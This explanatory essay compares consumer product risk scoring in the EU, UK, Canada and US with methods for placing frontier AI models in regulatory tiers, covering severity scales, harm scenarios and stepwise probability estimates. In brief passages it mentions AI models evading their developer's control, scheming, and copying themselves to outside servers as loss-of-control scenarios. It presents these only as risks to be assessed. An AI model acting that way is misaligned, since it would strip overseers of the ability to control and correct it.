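# Using consumer product risk scoring to sort frontier AI into tiers

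## What product risk scores decide, and what AI tiers decide

Product risk scoring is a family of methods that safety authorities use to grade dangerous consumer goods. An assessor judges how badly a product could hurt someone and how likely that is, then combines the two into a risk level. The level helps decide the response, which can range from a clearer warning label to a recall. Authorities across the European Union share one method for most non-food goods, while Britain, Australia and Canada have their own methods.

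Governments and AI developers also sort the systems they oversee or build into tiers, each with set safeguards or legal duties. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is hard to place in a tier because one model can have thousands of uses and its successor may be much more capable. Product safety methods might help, but risk scores and AI tiers serve somewhat different purposes.

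### The basic terms, on a ladder

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2018), a set of guidelines from the European Commission to national authorities, uses a ladder to explain risk. Anyone who climbs a ladder can fall off. That possibility is the ladder's hazard, the property through which it can cause harm, and no design removes it entirely.

Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. A fall from a ladder may cause a bruise or a fractured skull, so an assessor must describe a specific accident before assigning a severity. This description is called a harm scenario. For example, a weak rung snaps under the user's weight, and the user falls and breaks a wrist. The probability of harm is the chance that this whole sequence happens during the ladder's foreseeable lifetime. Climbing carefully lowers the probability without changing the hazard, just as gloves and goggles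 make a burn from drain cleaner less likely without making the liquid less corrosive.

Risk combines the severity of an injury with its probability, and the Commission's guidelines use a badly made hammer to show why both matter. Assessors who considered only severity would focus on the head shattering into someone's eye, however rarely that happens, while assessors who considered only probability might base the result on a very weak grip and overlook the possible blindness. So the assessor scores each scenario separately, and the highest result normally becomes the risk of the product.

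Exposure is how many people or systems encounter the hazard, how often and for how long. Suppose a ladder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone over its lifetime. If the maker sold 500, there will probably be no injuries; if it sold 500,000, there will be about 50. The EU method gives the ladder the same risk level in both cases, because it uses the probability for a single product. The number of buyers matters only later, in the decision about what to do. In the 2021 risk lexicon from Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), by contrast, the number of people a hazard could affect counts towards the level of the hazard, and therefore towards the risk.

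### Who scores products, and what follows

The European Union's general product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires manufacturers to analyse a product's risks before they sell it and to keep the technical documentation for ten years. If they later have reason to think the product is dangerous, they must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, warn consumers and inform the authorities. A withdrawal stops goods in the supply chain from reaching buyers, while a recall tries to get products back from people who already own them.

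Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police goods on the market, usually get involved after that. The OECD's *Product Risk Assessment Practices of Regulatory Agencies* (2016), which summarises workshops among regulators, notes that these authorities seldom take part in design and often assess a whole type of product across many suppliers, while a supplier assesses only its own products. They also use scores to decide how much attention to give each case. Australia's regulator, for instance, normally filed reports of less severe injuries without further estimates and ran its full calculation only for severe ones.

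Manufacturers and authorities use risk scores to answer different questions. A manufacturer may sell only safe products, so it should not use the scoring method to get a product just below the top risk level, and the Commission's guidelines expressly exclude that use. An authority typically has a suspect product and wants to know how urgent the case is. EU law defines the top level, "serious risk", as a risk that, on the basis of an assessment, calls for rapid intervention.

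The most binding consequence of a score is an EU-wide alert. When an authority or a company has acted against a product that poses a serious risk, the member state must report the measure within four working days through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous non-food products. The Commission then has four working days to check a complete notification and pass it on, and the other states report what they did about the same product. Reporting is optional for risks below the serious level. Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA) gives an example just below that level in its guide *Safety Gate*, which covers the rules before December 2024. A weak hammer head breaks and a fragment blinds the user in one eye. The hammer scores "high", so it needs no alert, but BAuA still classes it as a dangerous product that authorities must deal with.

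Beyond the alert, the score only loosely determines which measure an authority takes. A serious risk may lead to a withdrawal or recall, and a lower one may need only a label or better instructions, but the European Commission says "there is no automatic link from risk to action". An authority may act quickly on a modest risk because many households own the product. It may want a bottle cap changed because a child could choke to death on it, even if that is extremely unlikely.

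Two British ladder cases show that a lower risk grade does not always lead to milder action, though they are too few to establish a pattern. The first was a telescopic ladder that could not hold its claimed weight without collapsing. The *Product Safety Report* on it classes the risk as serious. Officials rejected the import at the border, and Amazon removed the listing. The second was a folding ladder for vehicles that had no maximum load warning. The *Product Safety Report* on that ladder records "a risk of injuries", without calling it serious, but officials also rejected it at the border and had it destroyed.

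Authorities can also act without scoring a product's risk. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *mGanna Sodium Hydroxide Pellet Bags Recalled Due to Risk of Serious Injury* (2026) covers about 3,240 bags of sodium hydroxide, the corrosive chemical in the EU guidelines' drain cleaner example. Nobody had reported an injury, but the bags were recalled because they lacked the child-resistant packaging that US law requires.

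The European Commission reports in *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (2026) that national authorities sent 4,671 alerts in 2025, the most since Safety Gate began in 2003 and more than twice the number in 2022. They also reported 5,794 follow-up actions, such as withdrawals, recalls, border stops and orders to online marketplaces to remove listings.

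### How Europe arrived at one method

A 2001 directive set up the alert system, under the name RAPEX, before there was an agreed way to score risk. For years, some assessors used a nomograph, a chart on which the user draws lines between printed scales to read off a result, while others used a matrix or the method that RAPEX recommended at the time. These methods shared general principles, but the European Commission writes in its guidelines that ways of quantifying risk kept changing, which led to "diverging results" and to arguments about them.

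In a single market, if one country grades a ladder's risk as serious and its neighbour grades it as medium, the same ladder can be the subject of an alert in one country and on sale in the other. Regulators in the OECD workshops reported a similar problem internationally, with products recalled in one jurisdiction sometimes still on sale in another. They attributed this partly to different assumptions in the assessments, and partly to politics, culture and how much risk a society will tolerate. A common scoring method can help with the assumptions but can do little about the other causes.

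The Commission issued common guidelines in 2010 and a further version in 2018. Their main remedy was to have the assessor write out the accident step by step and give each step its own probability, so that two people who disagree can find the step they disagree about. The guidelines also recommend discussing the result with perhaps three to five colleagues from different disciplines. BAuA calls product risk assessment "a subjective process" even when assessors use the guidelines.

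The 2023 product safety law then prompted a revision. According to the memorandum that opens the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 27.8.2024* (2024), an expert group with delegates from twelve member states, along with consumer organisations and industry experts, met four times between June and December 2023. The published version, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024), has bound national authorities since 13 December 2024. It keeps the harm scenario and the stepwise probabilities, and a risk grid combines severity and probability into one of four levels: low, medium, high or serious. It also lets authorities presume a serious risk for certain products without an individual assessment.

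Lawmakers evidently expected some disagreement over risk levels to continue. A state that reaches a different risk level from the original alert has to explain its assessment in detail. The European Union's product safety law also lets any state ask the Commission for an opinion when authorities disagree. The other states must take that opinion into "due account" but do not have to follow it.

### What a tier does for an AI model

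A product score usually concerns one product, or one type of product, that somebody already suspects is unsafe. An AI tier sets duties for a whole class of systems, often before any of them has hurt anyone. The EU's AI Act is the clearest legal example. *Risk levels*, a page from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), explains that the requirements on a system depend on its risk level, so a spam filter faces few rules or none. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes four tiers. The Act prohibits uses with unacceptable risk, regulates high-risk uses tightly, imposes transparency duties on limited-risk uses and leaves minimal-risk uses largely alone.

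For a frontier model, a tier might determine how much testing the developer must do before release, how well it must protect the model from theft, or who may use the model. These early decisions matter more for models than for ladders, because the remedies after release are less reliable. Under the AI Act, recall includes disabling a system. A developer can disable a model running on its own servers, but not the copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

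There are three main ways to assign the tier. A fixed high-risk list names the uses, products or capabilities that count as high risk, as the AI Act does for certain uses. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, and frontier developers commonly set such thresholds for themselves. With a graded risk score, an assessor would rate a model the same way as the ladder, by describing a harm, estimating its severity and probability, and reading off a level.

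A model that is very good at finding flaws in software would be assessed differently under a list of uses, a capability threshold and a graded score. With a list of uses, the assessor asks what the model is for, and "general assistant" may match nothing on the list. With a capability threshold, the assessor looks at how many flaws the model finds in tests. For a graded score, the assessor would also need to specify the attack, the attacker, the chance of success and the number of exposed computers. The same model might therefore score lower as a monitored online service than as a free download, even with identical test results.

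On paper, the AI Act starts from the graded approach. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official web version of the Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The product safety law combines the same two factors, and the only notable difference is that it mentions a hazard as the cause of the harm.

Yet the Act does not assign tiers by calculating that combination for each system. Ebers (2024), in a legal critique that asks whether the Act is truly risk-based, objects to the Act's "pre-defined, closed risk categories". The European Parliament's draft, as reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, came closer to grading risk. It defined a "significant risk" by its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and by whether it could affect one person, several people or a particular group. The final Article 3 omits that definition.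 *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* points out that such calculations are also difficult because the word "risk" implies quantities, while the Act also protects fundamental rights, and harm to a right calls for a qualitative judgement.

The Act treats the most advanced models separately, using something closer to a capability threshold. It ties "systemic risk" to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition of systemic risk also refers to the models' "reach", which means exposure.

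### What would make one method better

We can't test a scoring method for the gravest harms from frontier AI by comparing its scores with later accidents, because there is no long accident record. A clean record would prove little anyway. The European Commission cautions product assessors against treating an absence of accidents as a sign of low risk. That leaves tests of how a method behaves, and three of them seem fair to lists, thresholds and scores alike.

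A useful method puts cases that differ in risk at different levels, in the right order. It should rate a ladder that collapses under its rated load as a higher risk than one with a missing label. For AI, the corresponding pair might be two models of equal ability, one behind a monitored service and one free to download. Adding more levels does not help by itself, because models could still be assigned to them at random.

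The method should also give the same result whoever does the scoring. The OECD regulators' first principle, consistency, is that experts who use the same method on the same product should reach the same conclusion. Agreement is easy to get if the method doesn't have to separate models, since a rule that puts every frontier model in the top tier would produce perfect agreement. Fixed lists will probably produce more agreement than graded scores, because a score depends on probabilities that somebody has to estimate. Measuring the size of that gap requires studies of people actually scoring.

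A tier system should also keep up with change. Product assessors already face a mild form of this problem, because accident statistics go stale when a manufacturer alters a design. Under the European Union's product safety law, they must also consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where it has any. Frontier AI changes much faster than products such as ladders, and to stay current, a list has to be amended and a score needs new estimates. The bar in the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve. On a plain reading, however, a model that qualifies one year could drop out the next because stronger models had appeared, without having become any safer.

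## Scoring how bad the harm would be

Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, an assessor assigns each harm scenario one of four severity levels, based mainly on how much medical treatment the victim needs and how the injury affects their life afterwards. A parallel column covers other harms, such as damage to property, animals, the environment or public security.

| Level | Injury or illness | Other harm |
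|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs only first aid, normally without a doctor; recovery is usually complete | Usually reverses completely within a short time, without a specialist |
| 2 | May need a hospital visit but generally not admission; affects functioning for six months at most | Reverses within a certain period, with a specialist's help |
| 3 | Normally needs admission; affects functioning for more than six months or causes a permanent loss of function | Significant, and irreversible unless specialists make a significant effort |
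| 4 | Is or could be fatal, affects reproduction or offspring, or leaves the victim with more than about 10% disability | Large, and irreversible in several respects |

The injury column works fairly well because a doctor could check most of the answers, such as whether the patient went into hospital or was still limping after six months. The other column has no such markers, so an assessor has to decide whether a polluted stream has suffered a "significant" or a "large" negative effect. In the regulation's own words, it grades these harms "in more abstract terms". That column also applies only to products under a separate EU law on market surveillance, and only to interests that EU product legislation protects.

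Severity depends on the victim as well as the product, so assessors also consider which body part the hazard affects and how the user is likely to behave. In exceptional cases, a country can depart from the four levels for reasons such as its climate, but it must explain why.

### Britain, Canada and the United States

The UK government kept the four levels when it wrote its own method after leaving the EU. Its *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM)* (2024) lists example injuries for each level. A broken wrist is level 2, so the fall from the ladder with the weak rung belongs there. Losing the sight of one eye, as the user of the weak hammer did, is level 3, and losing the sight of both is level 4. The examples don't always fit the definitions. PRISM puts the amputation of a leg at level 3, but level 4 starts at about 10% disability, and most people would surely rate the loss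 of a leg above that.

PRISM's definition of harm includes psychological harm, but assessors don't normally score it. They note it at a later stage called risk evaluation, when officials consider matters such as public concern before deciding what to do. The guide's examples include the trauma of escaping from a burning house or of treating a choking child. This note can strengthen the case for action, but it can't move a product from level 2 to level 3. PRISM treats harm to animals, property and the environment in the same way. Leaving psychological harm out of the score is a reasonable shortcut for toasters, where such harm usually follows a physical accident, but it would be a poor fit for a chatbot whose main danger is to its users' mental health.

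Health Canada uses five levels: minor, moderate, severe, life-threatening or disabling, and fatal. Assessors apply the same scale to every type of hazard, so they can compare lead in children's jewellery with a sharp edge on a toy.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's hazard classes combine severity and likelihood. According to PPAI, a trade association for promotional products, the highest of the three, Class A, covers hazards where death or grievous injury is likely or very likely, or where serious injury is very likely. Because a less severe injury can reach Class A by being more likely, the class alone doesn't show how bad the injury would be. Keenan, Byers and Berglund (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, write that all three classes require corrective action, which suggests that the class matters mainly for urgency.

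### Where the product scales stop

The European, British and Canadian scales all reach their top level with a single victim. The EU's level 4 starts at about 10% disability and also covers any number of deaths. Canada partly solves this by giving deaths a separate level from permanent disability, but a thousand deaths still score the same as one.

PRISM comes closest to counting victims. Alongside the severity level, the assessor records whether one incident could cause multiple casualties, as a fire in a block of flats might. The answer is "yes" whether there could be two victims or two thousand. It doesn't change the severity level or the result from the risk grid, although officials take it into account later.

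This ceiling matters little for a product like a ladder. A ladder accident rarely hurts more than one or two people, and an authority that already plans a recall would gain little from a fifth or sixth level. Authorities can allow for many separate accidents by counting the ladders in use, but that count doesn't help with a single event with thousands of victims.

Because severity scores stop at 4, they barely distinguish between frontier AI harms. Suppose one model could help an attacker shut down a hospital's computers, and one patient dies as a result. Another could help bring down a regional power grid in winter, and thousands die. Both scenarios score 4. If nearly every scenario worth assessing scores 4, severity can't help rank models, and the ranking depends almost entirely on probability, which is harder to estimate.

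### Legal lines for catastrophic AI harm

Lawmakers have dealt with large-scale harm from AI by setting a threshold and calling everything above it catastrophic. The best-known threshold is in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The California State Assembly's analysis of the final bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

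The incident must also be of a listed type. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, mentions help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes without "meaningful human oversight"; and models that evade their developer's control. The definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information. It also excludes falls in the value of a company's shares, a very common kind of financial harm, because, as PolicyRisk points out, they aren't property damage under the law.

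The definition of catastrophic risk matters because large developers must assess that risk from their own internal use of frontier models. According to Mayer Brown (2025), they must also send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

The evidence on AI harm gives no particular reason to set the threshold at 50 people. An earlier version of California's bill set it at more than 100, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators halved that number but kept the $1 billion figure. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures as California's final law, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). That paper describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue its own goals covertly. DeepMind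 hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in economic impact, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

Other definitions set much higher thresholds. The UK's National Risk Register classifies an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that frontier developers share no standard number. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for risks that affect about 10% of the world's population, or 800 million people. That is about 16 million times California's number, although "affected" is a broader term than "killed or seriously injured". Two claims about catastrophic AI risk are therefore comparable only if they define the term similarly.

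A single cutoff also creates only two levels of severity. Fifty-one serious injuries and a million deaths both exceed California's, and everything below it is treated the same. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but reaches neither of California's numbers. The EU AI Act sets a much lower bar for a "serious incident", which includes serious harm to one person's health. But Gomez and colleagues point out that the Act gives developers no measurable test of "serious". They prefer EU rules for financial firms, which set several moderate triggers, such as an outage that lasts more than 24 hours or affects more than 100,000 clients.

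### How many levels from one death to a million

Scales for AI incidents have more levels than the statutes do, though the early ones did not use numbers. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) ranks events from an AI incident to a serious AI incident to an AI disaster. One scale in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, distinguishes "severe" harm to a "small number" of people from "critical" harm to many.

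A newer five-level scale does use numbers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks on it in a Delphi study, in which participants can revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. According to NIST's slide presentation *Global Perspective AI Incident Management*, level 2 covers injuries without deaths, level 3 covers 1 to 99 deaths, level 4 covers 100 to a million, and level 5 covers more than a million.

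Level 4 is so wide that it groups together harms of very different sizes. One of the experts estimated that AI-enhanced drones had already caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and that entire range falls within Level 4. As Saeri and colleagues describe the money bands, severe losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic losses begin above $100 billion, so a $30 billion loss has no level.

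A more even scale would make each level ten times worse than the last. The EU's risk grid already treats a step from level 2 to 3, or from 3 to 4, as equivalent to a tenfold change in probability, so this would be a natural extension. The number of levels is

levels = 1 + log(worst harm ÷ mildest harm) ÷ log(step size)

One death and a million deaths are six factors of ten apart, so the scale needs seven levels. The first covers 1 to 9 deaths, the second 10 to 99, and so on up to the seventh, which starts at a million. The table compares this scale with the others for a single incident. The SB 53 entries are for an incident of a listed type that causes less than $1 billion in property damage.

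| Deaths | EU and PRISM | Health Canada | SB 53 | Delphi study | Tenfold scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | Below the line | 3 | 1 |
| 60 | 4 | 5 | Catastrophic | 3 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 5 | Catastrophic | 4 | 4 |
| 2 million | 4 | 5 | Catastrophic | 5 | 7 |

Adding Canada's four non-fatal levels would bring the total to eleven, and extending the scale to cover the deaths of everyone alive would take three more. A scale only for frontier AI could leave out the lowest levels. If it started at 50 deaths, roughly California's threshold, five tenfold levels would reach a million.

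More levels are useful only if assessors can tell them apart, and probably no one can estimate the deaths from an unprecedented cyberattack to within a factor of ten. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues for broad bands for this reason. Its six severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, so the ratio between successive starting points grows from 20 to about 140.

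Broad bands make the uncertainty less visible without removing it. Suppose an assessor's best guess is 3,000 deaths, but the true figure could be 100 times lower or higher. The range from 30 to 300,000 deaths overlaps five of the seven tenfold levels and three of the six used by Wisakanto and colleagues. On either scale, the assessor should probably record the whole range instead of only the middle level.

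### Harms that deaths and dollars miss

Any scale that measures harm in both deaths and money implies an exchange rate between them. California's two numbers imply about $20 million per person killed or seriously injured, up from $10 million in the earlier version of the bill. The Delphi study's top level pairs a million deaths with $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death, about 1/200 of California's figure.

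For 18 of the 24 risks, the study's panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 at 10% or more on average, assuming nobody adds new safeguards. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, experts were instructed to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. A $100 billion loss with no deaths therefore counted as catastrophic, so these estimates are not forecasts of a million deaths.

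Damage to institutions is even harder to place on a severity scale. The Delphi study's top level also includes "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", and Saeri and colleagues admit that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The study's rubric draws on a ten-category scale from *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which explicitly does not claim that a level in one category equals the same level in another. Taking the highest level across categories assumes that they are equal. There was no category for harm to AI systems themselves, so the experts had to adapt the one for human rights, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view of the risk.

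Psychological harm tends to score too low. Gomez and colleagues tried a five-level scale on ten incidents. One was the creation of non-consensual sexual images with the chatbot Grok, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak. Another was psychological harm among chatbot users, including about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Both scored level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, because the scale had no good descriptions of distress or lost dignity and no way to add up harm across categories. The team still escalated both cases by judging many small events as a group, though it's not obvious which written criterion justified the higher score. The test was also small and run by the people who designed the framework.

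MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now has separate categories for psychological harm and epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true). But it rates one incident at a time, so it misses harm that builds up across many events. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal rise in their rate, as banks do with fraud losses.

Loss of control is hard to score for a different reason, because it is a stage in a harm scenario and not yet a harm. A model that copies itself to an outside server may not have hurt anyone. An assessor can score what the model might do next, but the severity score then depends on a guess. Gomez and colleagues would escalate such a case immediately, even if it had caused no harm, although Gomez and Machado acknowledge in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the field still lacks good definitions of loss-of-control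 incidents.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety group Apollo Research, plots twelve scenarios by severity and persistence. The mildest cause little harm and are fairly easy to contain, while worse ones do great damage that people can still contain at a high cost. Scoring persistence separately is an improvement on a single score. Using economic impact as a proxy is less convincing, because it means putting a price on a permanent loss of self-government.

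The EU's column for other harms might work better here, because it grades harm by reversibility and so could put a permanent seizure of power at level 4 regardless of how many people died. Gomez and colleagues also treat irreversibility as a separate test. They ask whether people can contain the incident, regain control, repair the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. But the EU column stops at level 4, as the injury column does, so a permanently ruined wetland could get the same score as a permanent seizure of power. An AI scale would therefore need to record both reversibility and the number of victims, with a separate threshold for each. Setting those thresholds is a value judgement, which Gomez and colleagues leave to "legitimate decision-makers".

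## Estimating probability by breaking an accident into steps

Because most severity scores are at the maximum, a graded ranking of frontier AI models would depend mainly on probability. Product assessors seldom have an injury rate, because a suspect product has usually not hurt anyone yet. Instead, they estimate the probability of injury by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in the harm scenario.

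### Three to five steps

Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, a harm scenario has at least three steps: the product has a defect or becomes dangerous during its foreseeable lifetime, this leads to an accident, and the accident causes harm. Assessors can divide these further, into up to five steps, and they start with an intended user who uses the product in a foreseeable way. They multiply the probabilities of the steps and place the result in one of eight bands. The highest band is for harms with a chance of 50% or more over the product's lifetime, and the lowest is for those with a chance of one in a million or less. Most bands in between span a factor of ten.

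Suppose a ladder has a weak rung, and the user could fall and break an ankle, a level 3 injury. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Step | Weak rung | Stronger rung |
|---|---|---|
| A rung breaks during the ladder's lifetime | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| The user falls | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| The fall breaks an ankle | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Whole scenario | 1/400 | 1/4,000 |
| Risk level at severity 3 | Serious | High |

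The change in one step turns a compulsory EU-wide alert into an optional one. A much smaller error could have the same effect, because the line between serious and high risk is at 1/1,000 for this severity. If an assessor overestimates all three steps by just over a third, they will estimate a probability of 1/400 for a ladder whose true probability is 1/1,000.

The hammer example in the European Commission's 2018 guidelines illustrates good evidence for each step. A test of the metal puts the chance that the hammer head breaks at 1/10. The other probabilities are estimated from geometry. The user's upper body fills about 1/10 of the space that the fragments could fly into, the head is about 1/3 of the upper body, and the eyes are about 1/20 of the head. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 1/6,000, though the result would be higher for a user who stands close to the wall. The Commission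 calls a single estimate for the whole accident a "guesstimate", which critics could use to discredit the entire assessment.

### Testing a shaky estimate

Most steps are harder to estimate than the size of an eye. For these, assessors can run a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation with higher or lower values to see whether the risk level changes.

The European Commission illustrates this with a candle that contains seeds. The seeds could catch fire, the flames could spread to the curtains, and someone in another room could die from the fumes. The first estimate of the overall probability is 0.00675, or about 1 in 150, which counts as a "serious" risk when the injury is fatal. The assessor put the chance that someone inhales the fumes at 5% but isn't sure. Lowering that chance to 0.1% reduces the overall probability to about 1 in 7,400, and the risk is still "serious". A further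 tenfold reduction lowers the risk level only to "high". When the risk level changes more easily than this, the Commission suggests using the higher level.

The UK government also suggests that the assessor find the nearest boundary between risk levels and work out how far the estimates would have to move to cross it. The candle would have to be about 68 times less likely to kill someone to drop below the serious level. The weak ladder's rating is much less robust, because it would change if the ladder were only 2.5 times less likely to break an ankle.

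The candle example changes only one step, so it doesn't show how errors in the same direction multiply. If the estimates for three steps are each three times too low, the overall probability will be 27 times too low. This is a particular concern for AI, because an assessor who underestimates a model at one step will probably underestimate it at the others too.

### When accident data are poor

A clean accident record does little to settle these doubts. Suppose people use 100 of the weak ladders, each with a 1/400 chance of breaking someone's ankle. There is a 78% chance that none of them ever does, even though the risk is serious. Authorities also tend to assess fairly new products, which makes a clean record even more likely.

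Accident statistics also have gaps. The UK government points out that they cover only past injuries that someone reported, and that they don't separate injuries from dangerous products from those involving legally safe ones. Its guide grades data by whether they match the scenario's product, use and hazard closely, partly or hardly at all. For most assessments, data of the best grade either don't exist or don't cover every step, so the assessor nearly always has to estimate something.

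Health Canada calculates a specific injury rate or probability when it has enough data. Otherwise, assessors score a set of statements about factors that contribute to the risk. Both methods lead to one of six likelihood levels, from "extremely rare" to "frequent", so a rating of "rare" might come from a large injury database or from a checklist. Health Canada therefore adds a rating for uncertainty. An AI score would need a similar rating, since nearly all the catastrophic scenarios would lack enough data to calculate a probability.

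### Where the scenario starts

Sometimes the choice of the first step matters more than any of the estimates. A worked example in *PRISM* (2024) concerns a rear-facing child car seat that may not protect the child's neck in a frontal crash. The assessor writes two scenarios for a potentially fatal injury. One starts before the crash:

0.25 (a child is in the seat) × 0.0024 (a frontal crash happens) × 0.0026 (the child suffers a serious neck injury) = 0.00000156

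The crash figure comes from an estimate of 0.12 collisions over a vehicle's life, of which 8% are head-on. The assessor then divides by four because the family uses the seat for about three of the car's twelve years. In the other scenario, the crash has already happened, so only the last step remains and the probability is 0.0026, about 1,700 times higher than in the first scenario.

*PRISM* labels the first result low and the second serious. The first label seems to be a mistake, because 1.6 in a million at severity 4 is medium on the method's grid. With that corrected, the scenarios are still two levels apart, and the assessor concludes that the public should not have to tolerate the seat.

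The UK government calls the results absolute risk and relative risk. Absolute risk remains the official risk of the product, while relative risk helps officials decide whether the risk is tolerable. This seems sensible for car seats and smoke alarms, which people buy to protect them in a crash or a fire. If the calculation included the chance of a crash or a fire, nearly any defect in these products would score low.

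AI safeguards raise the same problem. If the scenario starts before anyone tries to misuse the model, a weak filter against cyberattack help may get a low risk score because few users will try. If it starts with a determined attacker who already has access, the same filter may get a serious risk score. Either starting point is defensible, but a tier system can only compare models if every assessor uses the same one.

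### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying gives the right answer only if the probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

P(harm) = P(defect) × P(accident, given the defect) × P(injury, given the defect and the accident)

The last step in the car seat example doesn't meet this condition. It uses 0.0026, which is the number of spinal cord injuries in the United States in 2019 divided by the number of road accidents of every kind. It should use the chance of injury in a frontal crash for a child in a faulty seat. *PRISM* acknowledges that the true figure for frontal crashes could be significantly higher. The figure also doesn't account for the defect, because it covers everyone hurt in those accidents, whatever they were sitting in.

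An example from the 2018 guidelines follows the rule better. A plastic cover keeps children from poking things into an electrical socket, but pulling out a plug can remove the cover without the parents noticing. The European Commission gives a 1/2 chance that the child is playing unattended in this case, but 1/100 if the socket was unprotected from the start. The guidelines don't explain the difference. Presumably, parents who believe a socket is safe watch their child less closely around it. Using 1/100 in both cases would lower the estimated chance of a fatal shock from about 1 in 5,900 to about 1 in 300,000, and the risk level from serious to medium.

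*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software, for instance, is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an assessor thinks a new model is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of success at each step, or weak, with a 10% chance. If the assessor averages first, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four steps gives about 6%. The assessor should instead multiply first and then average. A strong model would complete the attack about 66% of the time and a weak one almost never, so the correct answer is about 33%.

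That fix is easy with a single source of uncertainty, but the number of possible links grows quickly with more sources. Five inputs form ten pairs, and ten inputs form 45. Jackson and colleagues note that trying to estimate every link may add more uncertainty than it removes. They see this as a good reason to keep models small.

### More steps, lower scores

Dividing a path into more steps should not change its total probability. If the user has a 1/10 chance of falling, then the chance of slipping, multiplied by the chance of failing to grab the ladder after a slip, must also be 1/10. In practice, assessors seldom give a step a probability of 1, so each extra step tends to lower the total. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to only 35%, even if the outcome was close to certain.

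Regulators know about this. The European Commission tells authorities to describe the "shortest path to harm" because each step may reduce the probability considerably. The UK government says that more than five steps are rarely necessary. The EU now sets a limit of five, whereas the socket cover scenario in its 2018 guidelines has seven. A limit makes scores easier to compare, but it doesn't remove the bias. An assessor who estimates each of five steps at half its true probability still gets an overall probability 32 times too low. The limit could also be awkward for a cyberattack with a dozen distinct stages, because the assessor would have to merge stages that need different evidence.

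Extra detail can also lower the score by making the scenario narrower. Suppose the weak ladder with a 1/400 risk has ten rungs, each equally likely to break first. An assessor who writes a separate scenario for each rung gets ten results of 1/4,000. Since the highest-scoring scenario normally sets the product's risk level, the ladder's rating drops from serious to high even though the ladder hasn't changed.

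The obvious remedy is to add the ten results together, which gives 1/400 again because only one rung can break first. The European Commission argues against adding risks, partly because an assessor could invent hundreds of scenarios and push the total up endlessly. That objection is fair when scenarios overlap, but these don't. The UK government allows some addition. In its guide, two independent hazards that each have a 1/1,500 chance of causing a level 3 injury add up to about 1.3 in 1,000, which raises the risk from high to serious. For an AI model that could help attackers in dozens of ways, scoring only the most likely one would leave out much of the risk.

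### Attackers who adapt

Weak ladder rungs break at a fairly steady rate, so testing a few ladders can help us estimate the risk for the rest, but attackers have no such steady failure rate because they can try again or switch to another method. If one attempt at a step has a 10% chance of success, and attempts are independent, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success. The probability of the step therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before someone notices. It can also fall if defenders fix the weakness after the first attack.

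Product regulators can mostly avoid this problem. Health Canada's *Risk Assessment Framework Summary* covers foreseeable misuse, such as assembling a product incorrectly, but typically excludes criminal activity. That exclusion is reasonable for products like ladders, but for frontier AI it would leave out most of the cyber-offence scenarios that the tiers are supposed to cover.

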